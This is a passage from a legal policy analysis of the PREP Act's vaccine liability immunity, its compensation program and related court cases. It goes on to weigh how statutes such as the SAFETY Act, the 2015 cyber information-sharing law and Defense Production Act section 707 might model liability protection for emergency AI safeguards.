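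In early 2021, as the vaccination campaign grew, HHS added retired health workers, students, midwives, paramedics and veterinarians who met training requirements to the people covered by the PREP Act. Later amendments let pharmacists give adults flu vaccines and hand out COVID-19 drugs. HHS justified including flu vaccines by arguing that a bad flu season on top of COVID-19 could overwhelm hospitals.

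Many of these steps were sensible. The country needed more people to give injections in early 2021, but the declaration has lasted far longer than that shortage. *Restoring Remedies for Serious Vaccine Injuries* (Maglio, 2026), published in a magazine for trial lawyers, points out that under the current end date, someone who carelessly gives a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2029 would still be immune from liability. The immunity will probably end sooner for drugs that never receive full approval, because they will stop being covered countermeasures for new patients when their EUAs end in June 2027.

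The Andes virus declaration is far narrower. Rodents carry the virus in South America, and it occasionally spreads between people in close contact. It can cause severe lung disease that kills roughly 38% of patients with serious breathing symptoms. On May 2, 2026, the World Health Organization learned of an outbreak on the cruise ship M/V Hondius, which had sailed from Argentina with 147 people on board. By May 8 there were eight confirmed or suspected cases, including three deaths. The US government brought 18 passengers home on May 10 and 11.

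No drug or vaccine had FDA approval for hantavirus. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to shield drugmakers pursuing hantavirus treatments* reported that favipiravir had stopped the virus in human cells in a laboratory and that Japan had conditionally approved the drug for influenza. This evidence was weak, so HHS limited the immunity to volunteers who received the drug under an investigational new drug application rather than an EUA. Such an application is FDA permission to give people an unapproved drug under research rules.

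HHS filed the declaration for publication on May 22, twenty days after the first report of the outbreak. Symptoms usually appear within 42 days of exposure, so anyone infected just before coming home would probably have fallen ill by about June 22. The declaration's end date of July 18 was nearly four weeks later, which left time for doctors to treat any close contacts the passengers infected.

This is a good model for a small emergency, because HHS matched the immunity to a known group and to the likely course of the disease. But the statute did not require it to. A legislature that wants emergency immunity to stay this narrow would have to write limits, such as a maximum duration, into the law.

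### One patient's route through the system

Suppose the health secretary has issued a declaration for Halvirin, and Ruth takes her first pill on March 3. Her doctors at first blame the fever for her liver damage. Ten months later, a specialist suspects the drug. Ruth must file a claim with the CICP by the following March 3, which is less than two months away. She sends in her medical records and the specialist's opinion.

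She has been unable to work for two years by the time HRSA decides her claim. She earned $60,000 a year and has no dependents, so two-thirds of her lost pay comes to $80,000. Her disability insurance has paid $30,000, which leaves $50,000 for the program to pay. Her treatment cost $200,000 and her health insurance covered $185,000, so the program pays the other $15,000. The total is $65,000. The program pays nothing for the remaining third of her lost pay or for living with a damaged liver.

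If HRSA decides that the fever could equally well have caused the damage, she gets nothing. She can ask for reconsideration, but she can't appeal to a court.

Ruth must apply to the program before she can bring a willful-misconduct suit. She can go to court if HRSA denies her claim, if it takes more than 240 days to decide, or if Congress hasn't funded the program. The deadline for suing doesn't run while her claim is pending. If HRSA offers her money, she has to choose between taking it and suing.

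A suit against the hospital would fail because the double dose was an accident. A suit against the company would currently fail because the government has taken no enforcement action. The FDA did revoke Halvirin's authorization after a trial showed that the drug didn't work, but it did not accuse anyone of misconduct.

Suppose prosecutors later discover that the company knew from the start that Halvirin didn't work. The third element would be much easier to prove, because a drug with no benefit can only do harm. Ruth could file her suit, but the court would have to pause it until the prosecution ended. If the company were convicted, she could resume the suit and try to prove all three elements herself. But if she had already accepted the $65,000, she could not sue the company.

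## How courts and injured people have fared under the PREP Act

Vaccine makers have had little trouble relying on the immunity. One trial court let an injured volunteer sue AstraZeneca, but an appeals court reversed that decision in July 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Tenth Circuit Holds That PREP Act Preempts Vaccine Breach of Contract Claim* (2026), which takes the drug companies' side, no other American court had accepted any theory of liability against a vaccine manufacturer. The immunity has been much less predictable for nursing homes and schools.

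### Nursing homes that failed to protect residents

In *Estate of Maglioli v. Alliance HC Holdings*, the estates of residents who died of COVID-19 sued New Jersey nursing homes in state court for negligence. JD Supra's *PREP Act Preemption* recounts that the homes moved the cases to federal court. The homes relied on "complete preemption", the idea that a federal law can cover a subject so fully that any claim about it belongs in federal court. Ordinary preemption is only a defense, which a state court can also consider.

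The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the cases back to state court in October 2021 because the PREP Act creates a federal claim only for willful misconduct, and the estates had alleged negligence. HHS had endorsed complete preemption that January, but the court gave no deference to the agency's advisory opinions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nursing Home Litigation Trends and the PREP Act*. The Third Circuit left the state court to decide whether the immunity might still defeat the claims, according to the American Health Law Association's *Third Circuit Says COVID-19 Wrongful Death Actions*.

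The Fifth Circuit also rejected complete preemption in March 2022, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Mitchell v. Advanced HCS LLC* (2022). In *April Carroll v. Comprehensive Healthcare Management Services LLC* (2024), the Third Circuit applied *Maglioli* to a case about a man who did housekeeping and laundry at a Pennsylvania nursing home.

Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supported the estates, had argued that general neglect is not the "use" of a countermeasure. Several trial courts agree, including the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, which held that the act protects people who use countermeasures but not people who fail to. Under this reading, a nursing home that tests a nurse with a faulty kit and misses her infection is probably immune, while a home that never tests its staff is not. This gives homes a reason to use countermeasures, though HHS has made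 this distinction less clear by extending immunity to some decisions to withhold a scarce dose.

### Children vaccinated without consent

In 2021, workers at a school clinic in Vermont mistakenly gave a COVID-19 vaccine to a six-year-old boy whose parents had not wanted it. His parents, Dario and Shujen Politella, sued the state and the school district. In July 2024, the Vermont Supreme Court agreed with a lower court that the defendants were immune, as VTDigger's *Vermont Supreme Court dismisses complaint in accidental Covid-19 vaccination case* (2024) reported.

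ABC News' *Vermont ruling does not say schools can vaccinate children without parental consent* explains that the court decided only that people protected by the act are immune from state lawsuits. The ruling did not give schools permission to vaccinate children against their parents' wishes, although some people online claimed that it did. The parents asked the US Supreme Court to take the case that November. Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for defense lawyers, called the Vermont case easy but complained that several other courts had refused to apply the act.

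The allegations in the North Carolina case, *Happel*, are worse. In August 2021, Tanner Smith, a 14-year-old football player, went to a clinic for a COVID-19 test that his school required before he could return to practice. The clinic also gave vaccines. According to the North Carolina Court of Appeals' *Happel v. Guilford Cnty. Bd. of Educ.* (2026), the family alleges that workers could not reach Tanner's mother by phone and did not ask his stepfather, who was waiting outside in his car. The family also alleges that Tanner said he had come only for a test, but one worker told another to "give it to him anyway".

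In March 2025, North Carolina's supreme court barred the family's claim for battery (unlawful physical contact) but let them pursue claims under the state constitution. It read the PREP Act as covering only tort injuries, which arise from civil wrongs such as negligence and battery. Two justices dissented. One, Allison Riggs, wrote that the majority "explicitly rewrites an unambiguous statute", Carolina Journal's *Split NC Supreme Court permits teen’s forced COVID vaccination suit* reported.

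On June 17, 2026, the Court of Appeals returned the constitutional claims to the trial court. North Carolina allows such claims only when people have no other adequate remedy under state law. The PREP Act had blocked the other remedies, so the immunity helped the case continue. The trial court must still decide whether the school board and the private medical society that ran the clinic were acting with the state's authority, and whether the claims have merit.

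A private pharmacy in North Carolina could probably still rely on PREP Act immunity, because constitutional claims can generally be brought only against the government and those acting with it. A school that hosts a clinic can be less sure that the immunity will protect it.

### Two suits against Pfizer

Texas sued Pfizer in 2023 under the state's consumer-protection law. Texas Scorecard's *AG Paxton Pursues Lawsuit Against Pfizer for Knowingly Misrepresenting COVID-19 Vaccine Efficacy* quotes Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton accusing the company of misrepresenting how safe and effective its vaccine was. One claim he challenged was that the vaccine was 95% effective.

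Texas argued that this figure misled people because few participants in either group of Pfizer's trial fell ill. About 0.75% of the placebo group did, compared with 0.04% of the vaccine group, so the vaccine lowered a participant's risk by less than one percentage point. Both figures are accurate, but the percentage-point reduction would have grown if the trial had run longer.

On December 30, 2024, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed Texas's suit against Pfizer in a two-page order (*Texas v. Pfizer*, 2024). He found that Pfizer was immune, that federal law preempted the state's claims, and that Pfizer's statements were not connected to any consumer transaction. Pfizer had argued that the federal government was the only US buyer of its vaccine, according to Bexis (2025).

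The order gives other courts little guidance because it mostly adopts Pfizer's reasons without explaining them. It also doesn't discuss whether a state's suit for fines is a "claim for loss", which it may not be, since the state itself has not been injured. Texas appealed in January 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Pfizer in the case, still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026 on its page *Texas v. Pfizer Inc* (2025).

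In the second suit, a couple, the Sookras, sued Pfizer, federal officials and a pediatrician's office, alleging that their child died after receiving a COVID-19 vaccine. A single judge dismissed the case, but the D.C. Circuit revived it because the PREP Act requires three judges to make that decision in a willful-misconduct suit. The appeals court did not consider whether the couple had a good case. Curley (2026) reported the ruling on August 3 in *Pfizer COVID Vaccine Suit Needs 3-Judge Court, Panel Finds*.

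### A volunteer's contract with AstraZeneca

Brianne Dressen joined a trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in November 2020. The consent form promised that the company would pay reasonable costs of treating any injury the vaccine caused. It also warned that a federal order might limit her right to sue. She suffered debilitating injuries after the injection. AstraZeneca rejected her request for compensation, and she sued for breach of contract.

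A trial judge let the suit go ahead in November 2024, reasoning that a vaccine can't by itself break a promise. Three Tenth Circuit judges disagreed in *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, decided on July 23, 2026. The act covers "all claims for loss" and defines loss as "any type of loss", without distinguishing between tort and contract. Less than two months before passing the act, Congress had expressly excluded certain contract claims from an immunity for gun makers, so it knew how to write such an exception. An exception for contracts would also be easy to exploit, because a lawyer can often redescribe an injury from a product as a broken promise that the product was safe.

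The judges then asked whether Dressen would have suffered her losses without the vaccine. She would not have, so the vaccine was one cause of them, even if AstraZeneca's refusal to pay was another. Some contract claims would fail this test. For example, if AstraZeneca failed to pay a trucking company for delivering the vaccine, it would owe the money whether or not anyone took a dose.

The trial judge had worried that immunity would let a company promise volunteers $125 per visit and then refuse to pay. The appeals court did not decide whether the immunity goes that far, but said that even if it does, that result would not be absurd enough to override the statute's wording. It also found the North Carolina majority's reading of "loss" unpersuasive.

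Dressen could still win, because the Tenth Circuit told the trial court to decide whether a company can waive PREP Act immunity and, if so, whether AstraZeneca did so in the consent form. Arnold & Porter (2026), which represents AstraZeneca, says the appeal raised a question with no precedent. Appeals courts in other parts of the country are free to answer it differently.

*Dressen* matters for any AI law meant to protect companies that break contracts in an emergency. Suppose a cloud provider has promised a bank uninterrupted access to an AI model, but cuts off that access because attackers are using the same model. The bank loses $2 million and sues. An immunity limited to negligence would not protect the provider, which broke its promise deliberately. Copying the phrase "all claims for loss" might work, but AstraZeneca needed more than 20 months to overturn one judge's narrower reading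 of it. Mentioning contracts explicitly in the statute would be safer.

The PREP Act's causation rule would also fit badly, because it covers losses from *using* a product, while the bank's loss comes from being unable to use one. That difference mattered in the nursing-home cases. Lawmakers could still require companies to keep their promises to compensate injured people, since companies rarely have a good reason to break those promises in an emergency.

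### What the compensation program has paid

Dressen has also applied to the CICP. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these results for COVID-19 claims as of June 1, 2026.

| Stage | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Awaiting a decision | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible for compensation | 109 |
| Paid | 60 |

HRSA has found only about 1.5% of decided claims eligible. It hasn't paid 49 of the eligible claims. It is still working out the benefits for 45 of them, and the other four involved no expenses that the program covers.

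Most of the refusals had little to do with whether a product caused the injury. HRSA refused 2,944 claims because people did not send the medical records it requested, 2,633 because they missed the one-year deadline, and 264 because the product was not covered or the claimant did not name it. Another 1,457 lacked enough proof or did not involve a covered injury. The success rate among these 1,457 and the 109 successful claims is still only about 7%. The claims refused for other reasons might not have succeeded more often, since people with weak evidence may be less likely to send in their records.

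The program was also unprepared for so many claims. GAO reports that it received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 about COVID-19 products by June 2024, and that it had decided only a quarter of all its claims by then. It has since decided claims faster, but nearly half of the COVID-19 claims are still pending.

Payments can be tiny because the program covers only what insurance and other sources don't. HRSA (2025) lists payments of $182.20 for a shoulder injury from the 2009 swine flu vaccine and $30.93 for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Most of the few COVID-19 awards made by mid-2024 were under $10,000, though one was about $370,000, the size of the standard death benefit.

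The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which covers routine vaccines, has a far better record. By 2025, it had compensated roughly 12,000 of the 25,000 or so claims decided since 1988 and had paid more than $5 billion. But the comparison exaggerates how much harsher the CICP is, for several reasons:

- **Proof.** Claimants in the older program only have to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury, and its injury table often spares them even that.
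- **Settlements.** HHS settles many of the older program's cases without accepting that the vaccine was to blame.
- **Lawyers.** Unlike the CICP, the older program usually pays claimants' lawyers, who can collect the records and turn away hopeless cases.
- **Products.** Researchers have studied routine vaccines for decades. The CICP covers new vaccines as well as drugs, tests and other devices.

The effect of the deadline is easier to judge. At least some of the 2,633 late claims would have met the older program's three-year limit.

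### Did immunity change what manufacturers did?

There is good evidence that manufacturers hold back products when they fear lawsuits. In 1976, they left swine flu vaccine in bulk vats because they had no insurance. In the early 1980s, parents sued over injuries they blamed on the whooping cough vaccine. The vaccine's price rose steeply, and by the end of 1984 only one company was distributing it nationally. In 2005, President George W. Bush linked lawsuits to the falling number of vaccine makers, in remarks that Pfizer quoted in the Texas case. But companies also left because childhood vaccines earned them little money.

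During COVID-19, manufacturers asked foreign governments for indemnity, a promise to pay whatever a company might owe injured people. An AstraZeneca executive said in July 2020 that his company could not take the risk of side effects appearing years later. In February 2021, Philippine officials blamed the delay of a Pfizer shipment on the lack of an indemnity agreement.

The effect of the PREP Act itself is much harder to measure. The immunity applied to every COVID-19 vaccine maker in the United States from the start, so there are no unprotected companies to compare them with. The government was also offering billions of dollars for doses. Pfizer might have gone ahead with weaker protection, or waited for Congress to pass something like the 1976 law.

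The evidence also doesn't show that injured people had to lose their right to sue. Manufacturers took part in the 1976 program even though patients could sue the government. Indemnity can also let patients sue the company while the government pays. Both arrangements protect manufacturers' finances but cost taxpayers more, and with indemnity, companies still have to deal with the lawsuits themselves.

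### Speed, trust and care

Defenders of the immunity care most about speed. At a hearing in November 2025, AstraZeneca's lawyer argued that Congress had chosen rapid development "without the looming threat of litigation" (Bloomberg Law, *AstraZeneca Argues Right to Life-Saving Vaccines in Injury Row*, 2025). The Tenth Circuit accepted that fear of ruinous lawsuits could make companies hesitate. Critics can answer that the government could remove this fear by taking on the liability itself, but negotiating separate agreements with thousands of suppliers, clinics and pharmacies could take months.

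Immunity also makes insurance easier to buy, since an insurer can charge less when almost no claim can succeed. But it doesn't eliminate legal costs, and the nursing homes spent years arguing over which court should hear their cases. The Tenth Circuit reduced the problem by letting AstraZeneca appeal before trial, reasoning that the act protects companies from being sued as well as from paying damages.

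The CICP's results, however, are the best argument that injured people get too little in return for the immunity. Congress could fix the program and leave the immunity intact, as a defender of the act might point out, but it has had the power to do so since 2005, and injured people have no other way to press for a change.

Critics also worry that the immunity damages trust. Dressen's lawyer told the Tenth Circuit that AstraZeneca had persuaded volunteers to take an experimental product by promising to cover their costs, according to Courthouse News. Dressen warned in her written argument that honest people would avoid dealing with companies that could break such promises. The court replied that she had not explained why immunity for broken promises would damage trust more than immunity for carelessness. Her worry still seems reasonable for clinical trials, because volunteers read the promise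 before deciding whether to take part.

The final objection is that people who can't be sued may take less care. For manufacturers, FDA inspections and the threat of prosecution partly replace lawsuits. Those checks do much less to control a clinic worker who ignores a boy's objections. State licensing boards can discipline health workers, but discipline doesn't compensate the patient.

### Bills to repeal or reform the act

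In July 2025, Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky introduced the PREP Repeal Act, which would abolish the law. Repeal would let people sue over products in future emergencies but would also bring back the insurance problem of 1976.

A more modest approach is to move COVID-19 vaccine claims into the program for routine vaccines. In 2023, Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Lloyd Smucker proposed this in the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, which would also have given people five years to file and raised the limits on payments. The bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025. It would have helped people injured by vaccines without exposing manufacturers to ordinary lawsuits, but people injured by COVID-19 drugs or devices would have stayed in the CICP.

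## What liability protection for AI safeguards would have to cover

If Congress copied the PREP Act's broad wording for AI, a developer might be immune from claims about the model that caused the emergency as well as claims about the fix. A drafter can avoid this by starting from the specific actions companies need to take in an AI emergency and checking who might sue over each.

### Four acts that could lead to lawsuits

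| Act | Likely claimant | Likely claim | Protection that exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a hurried safeguard | A customer whose legitimate work it blocks, or someone who depends on that customer | Breach of contract; negligence | Limits on liability in the customer's contract |
| Obeying an order to withdraw a model | A business that relies on the model | Breach of contract | Contract clauses on government action; a few statutes, depending on which law the order uses |
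| Sharing threat information with rivals or the government | A user wrongly named as a threat; customers of companies that act together | Defamation; disclosure of private messages; antitrust violation | A 2015 law, mainly for cyber threats |
| Testing another company's system | The system's owner | Unauthorized access; breach of the terms of use | The owner's consent |

Contracts already give developers considerable protection when they deploy a safeguard in a hurry. A developer's standard terms usually limit how much a customer can recover and let the developer suspend the service. But a bank or hospital may have negotiated stronger promises from the developer, and people outside the contract never agreed to any limit. If an emergency filter stops a hospital's software from reading scans for a day and a patient's stroke goes untreated, the patient could sue the developer for negligence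 regardless of the hospital's contract.

A company that withdraws a model mainly breaks promises to its customers. Many commercial contracts excuse a company when government action prevents it from performing. Such a clause should cover a formal order, but may not cover an informal request like the one that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could legally have refused.

Sharing information can hurt innocent people. If it led several developers to cut off a vaccine researcher's account by mistake, she could sue for defamation or for the disclosure of her messages.

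Testing probably needs liability protection the least. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model may want to know whether it also works on a competitor's. Its engineers could test this in an hour with an ordinary paid account, but the competitor's terms may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards. The simplest solution is to ask the competitor for permission, which it has good reason to give. Broad immunity for testing would also be dangerous. For example, a loosely worded law might have stopped Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over the July 2026 attack.

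### The SAFETY Act of 2002

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, makers of security equipment faced a liability problem much like the vaccine makers'. If a bomb detector missed a bomb, victims' claims could bankrupt its manufacturer. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act, which lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) review a product in advance and limit the seller's liability if terrorists attack. U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) sets out two levels of protection.

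The first is designation. DHS considers whether the product works, how large the seller's potential liability is, how much danger the public would face without the product, and whether the seller would probably keep it off the market without protection. A seller that gets the designation must buy liability insurance in an amount DHS sets, and its total liability for one attack can't exceed that amount. Courts can't award punitive damages. According to DHS's *Designations*, a designation normally lasts five years, and anything the seller deploys in that time stays protected for as long as it is in use.

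The second level, certification, requires a fuller review, in which DHS must conclude that the product is safe and will perform as intended. Courts then presume that the seller has the "government contractor defense", which normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications and disclose the dangers they know about. The DHS review largely replaces the proof that a company would otherwise have to offer (Inside Government Contracts, 2015). A victim can defeat the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS. In September 2026, for instance, DHS certified a Northrop Grumman system that checks mailrooms for anthrax (DHS, *Approved Technologies*).

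Suppose DHS requires the maker of a bomb detector to carry $50 million of insurance. The detector misses a bomb, and the victims prove losses of $400 million. With a designation, the company and its insurer pay at most $50 million, or 12.5 cents for each dollar lost. With a certification, they probably pay nothing. The act has no fund to cover the remaining losses.

DHS has already applied the SAFETY Act to AI by designating ZeroEyes' gun detection software. A consultant for the company told Security Systems News that it was the first AI-based gun detection product to receive the designation. ZeroEyes had to show that the software had been thoroughly tested and had a history of successful use.

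A safeguard written over a weekend has no such history, and engineers may change it every day. DHS could more easily review something that exists before the emergency, such as a tool for switching users back to an earlier model or the developer's procedure for building and checking filters. The Heritage Foundation's *Expand the SAFETY Act to Make the U.S. More Secure* argues that DHS could already make better use of the act for cybersecurity tools.

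The act also applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an "act of terrorism" occurred. That term covers only unlawful conduct involving methods meant to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. Harm from a flaw in an AI system, with no attacker involved, would not qualify. Even after an obvious attack, it can be unclear whether the act applies. After a gunman fired on a Las Vegas concert from a hotel in 2017, the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, argued that the act protected it because a security contractor at the concert held a certification. DHS had made no determination about the shooting, and the parties settled before a court decided whether MGM needed one.

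Two features of the SAFETY Act would still be worth copying. Advance review keeps out useless products, and asking whether a seller would hold back without protection is a good test of whether immunity is necessary. An AI law could grant immunity only to products that meet that test. But the Act offers little guidance on a company that supplies both the hazard and the safeguard, since a company that sells bomb detectors does not make the bombs.

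### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Companies often learn about a cyberattack before the government does, but may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes the law Congress passed to encourage them to share information with the government and one another.

The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as malicious code or a method of defeating a security control. Before sharing one, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. If it follows the rules, nobody can sue it over the sharing, and competitors can exchange the information without violating antitrust law. The law also limits how regulators can use what they receive.

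Some AI threats fit this law well. Developers could probably share details of a trick that makes an AI agent hand over passwords, because the trick defeats a security control. A jailbreak that gets advice on growing a dangerous virus is harder to fit in, because it threatens people rather than computers or data. The law also leaves contracts in force, so a developer that has promised a bank not to disclose its data could still face a claim for breaking that promise.

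Hunton, a law firm, notes that the law also authorizes companies to monitor networks and operate defensive measures. This authorization is about the closest existing protection for a hurried safeguard, but it is weak. The explicit bar on lawsuits covers monitoring and sharing but not defensive measures. A company also needs the owner's written consent to protect someone else's system.

The law's main problem in 2026 is that Congress keeps letting it expire. It first expired on September 30, 2025, and companies had no protection for new sharing until Congress extended it on November 12 (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). It lapsed again at the end of January 2026. A law signed on February 3 revived it through September and backdated the protection to the original expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*).

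Mayer Brown (2025) advised that information shared before the first lapse would stay protected. The backdating later helped companies that had kept sharing during the gap, but a lawyer advising such a company in October 2025 could not have counted on it. In an emergency, companies need to know whether they are protected before they act.

A stopgap funding bill has since extended the law to December 11, 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul as the obstacle to a longer renewal; he wants the law to address free-speech concerns. It also quotes industry groups warning that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, depends on the law's protections.

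Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House has already put the renewal and a definition of AI in its annual defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate failed to open debate on its own version in July, by a vote of 50 to 46. Another short extension is quite possible, since Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists temporary renewals among the likely outcomes for expiring laws in December.

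A bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also renew the law through fiscal year 2035, according to Mollenkamp's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The draft would require AI developers to report imminent catastrophic risks to the government within 24 hours. This requirement makes protection for sharing more important, because it would be unfair to let someone sue a company for an honest mistake in a report it was ordered to make.

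### Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

The best existing model for protecting a company that obeys a government order is Section 707 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (50 U.S.C. § 4557). It protects people from damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later declares the order invalid.

Without section 707, a developer that received an order of doubtful legality would have to guess how a court might rule. Its customers could sue it for obeying an unlawful order, and the government could punish it for refusing a lawful one. Section 707 protects the developer if it obeys, whether or not the order is lawful, so it can act at once and leave others to argue about legality.

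Section 707 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense in court but doesn't promise to cover their losses. Two companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under government orders settled with veterans and then asked the government to repay them. The Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1996 for this reason.

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act also does not cover orders issued under other laws. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, so section 707 would not have protected Anthropic from a customer's claim. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let officials order AI shutdowns, has no immunity for companies that comply.

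The president's economic sanctions law, reproduced in a Brennan Center (2020) collection of emergency statutes, also protects people from liability for anything they do "in good faith" in reliance on an instruction under that law. A customer could dispute a developer's good faith by alleging that it was glad to withdraw an unprofitable model and used the order as an excuse. Section 707 avoids that argument, but it still requires the loss to result from complying with the order. If an order covers foreign users and the developer also cuts off Americans, the developer may have to show that it couldn't separate the two groups.

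Section 707 of the Defense Production Act is permanent, but most of the act's other powers are temporary. In February 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gave their expiry date as September 30, and the service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill to extend them by five years. The act was still in use on October 22, when President Trump invoked it to support oil production, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. But the act exists mainly to get companies to produce things, so it is an awkward basis for ordering a company to withdraw an AI model.

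Voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect companies against breach-of-contract claims as well as antitrust claims. A company has a defense if it broke a contract mainly because it was carrying out an approved plan in an emergency. It must still limit the customer's losses as far as it can.

### Two bills to protect AI developers in general

The SAFETY Act, the 2015 law and section 707 each protect against liability for responding to a threat. Some lawmakers have proposed going much further and protecting AI developers from liability for harm that their own products cause.

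In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), known as the RISE Act. The bill covers errors by AI products that licensed professionals use to serve clients. If a doctor relied on an AI system that missed a dangerous drug interaction, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer.

To qualify for immunity, the developer must publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior and a description of its testing and limitations. It must also give professionals clear warnings about known failures. After discovering an important new failure, the developer has 30 days to update the documents, and it loses the immunity if it misses that deadline and the delay causes harm. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

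In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), the senator denied that the RISE Act creates "blanket immunity". That is fair, since the bill leaves out ordinary consumers and requires developers to disclose a lot. It would have taken effect in December 2025, but PolicySoup's bill tracker, *RISE Act of 2025*, still showed it in committee in mid-2026.

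Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, went further. It would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from criminal-type conduct by an AI acting without meaningful human involvement. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol before release.

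Under the bill's wording, the shield could block lawsuits against a careless developer whose model helped someone kill 100 people with a chemical weapon, but if 99 people died, their families could still sue under ordinary law. The bill requires the developer to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so a company that stopped monitoring for misuse a week after release might keep its protection. The bill also offers victims no compensation from another source.

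State Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026, and Cutinello described it as an initiative of OpenAI. In April, *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) relayed WIRED's report that the company supported it. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass and set a "very low" bar. By May, OpenAI had changed its position, or at least explained it differently. OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told senators that "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to the May edition of *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill for its approach to safety rules and had said nothing about the safe harbor.

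The Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The state instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that SB 315 will require independent annual audits of large developers from 2028, and that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

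### The moral-hazard argument

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. The argument against a general shield is that a developer who doesn't pay for the harm its model causes has less reason to prevent it. Economists often put this as a simple comparison. A precaution is worth buying, from the developer's point of view, if

Δp × L > c

where Δp is how much the precaution lowers the chance of a disaster, L is what the developer would have to pay if the disaster happened, and c is what the precaution costs.

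Suppose a developer could spend $3 million on extra testing before releasing a model, and the testing would lower the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The testing would prevent an average of $10 million in harm.

| What the developer would pay after a disaster | Average saving to the developer from testing | Would it pay for the testing? |
|---|---|---|
| The full $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
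| At most $100 million | $1 million | No |
| Nothing | $0 | No |

Real developers have other reasons to be careful. A disaster would drive away customers and probably bring new regulation, and many of their staff care about safety for its own sake. Liability is also weaker in practice than in the first row, because victims may struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model, and no company could pay for a catastrophe costing trillions of dollars. So for the worst disasters, a shield removes an incentive that was already too small. But SB 3444's protection for property damage would have started at $1 billion, and a large AI developer could pay a judgment of that size.

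The same comparison supports a narrow liability protection for safeguards. Suppose an emergency filter would prevent $5 million of harm to strangers but cost paying customers $1 million in lost work. The developer should clearly install it. But the customers have contracts and know why their work stopped, while the strangers may never learn that their attacker used the model. A developer that considers only lawsuits might therefore leave the filter off. Protecting it from the customers' claims removes that incentive.

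Even narrow protection creates some moral hazard. A developer who knows that blocked customers can't sue might save money by not building a precise filter before release, then install a crude one in an emergency.

### Four ways to limit the damage

The first reply to the moral-hazard argument is to protect only the safeguard. The narrow definition of a safeguard that suits emergency permissions, a change that restricts an existing model or access to it, would also work here. Liability protection could then cover only the losses that this change causes.

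A definition alone may not be enough, because lawyers can connect almost any loss to a safeguard that failed. The law should explicitly exclude the original hazard from the protection. A court could ask whether the loss would have happened without the safeguard. If so, the safeguard didn't cause it, and the claim can go ahead. This test is much narrower than the PREP Act's.

Another reply is to make protection depend on what the developer did before the emergency, such as testing the model and preparing a rollback plan. This answers the worry about crude filters, but if every customer could dispute in court whether the testing was good enough, the developer would again face the uncertainty the law was meant to remove. One solution, modeled on the SAFETY Act, is to have someone check in advance and issue a certificate. A developer would lose its protection only if it had lied to get the certificate.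 Audits like those in Illinois could supply much of the evidence.

Finally, the law could provide compensation for people who lose their right to sue. The PREP Act's compensation program is a poor model, so an AI fund should give people several years to file and let them appeal. Developers could finance the fund through a charge that, like an insurance premium, rises when their safeguards hurt people, so that careless developers would still pay for some of their mistakes. The fund could concentrate on physical injuries because businesses can insure themselves against lost income, though developers should at least refund fees for service they didn't provide.

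### A draft clause and two claims

One clause need not cover all four acts. Congress could protect sharing by renewing the 2015 law and adding dangerous AI misuse to it, and testing can mostly rely on consent. A clause for hurried safeguards and withdrawal orders might read like this:

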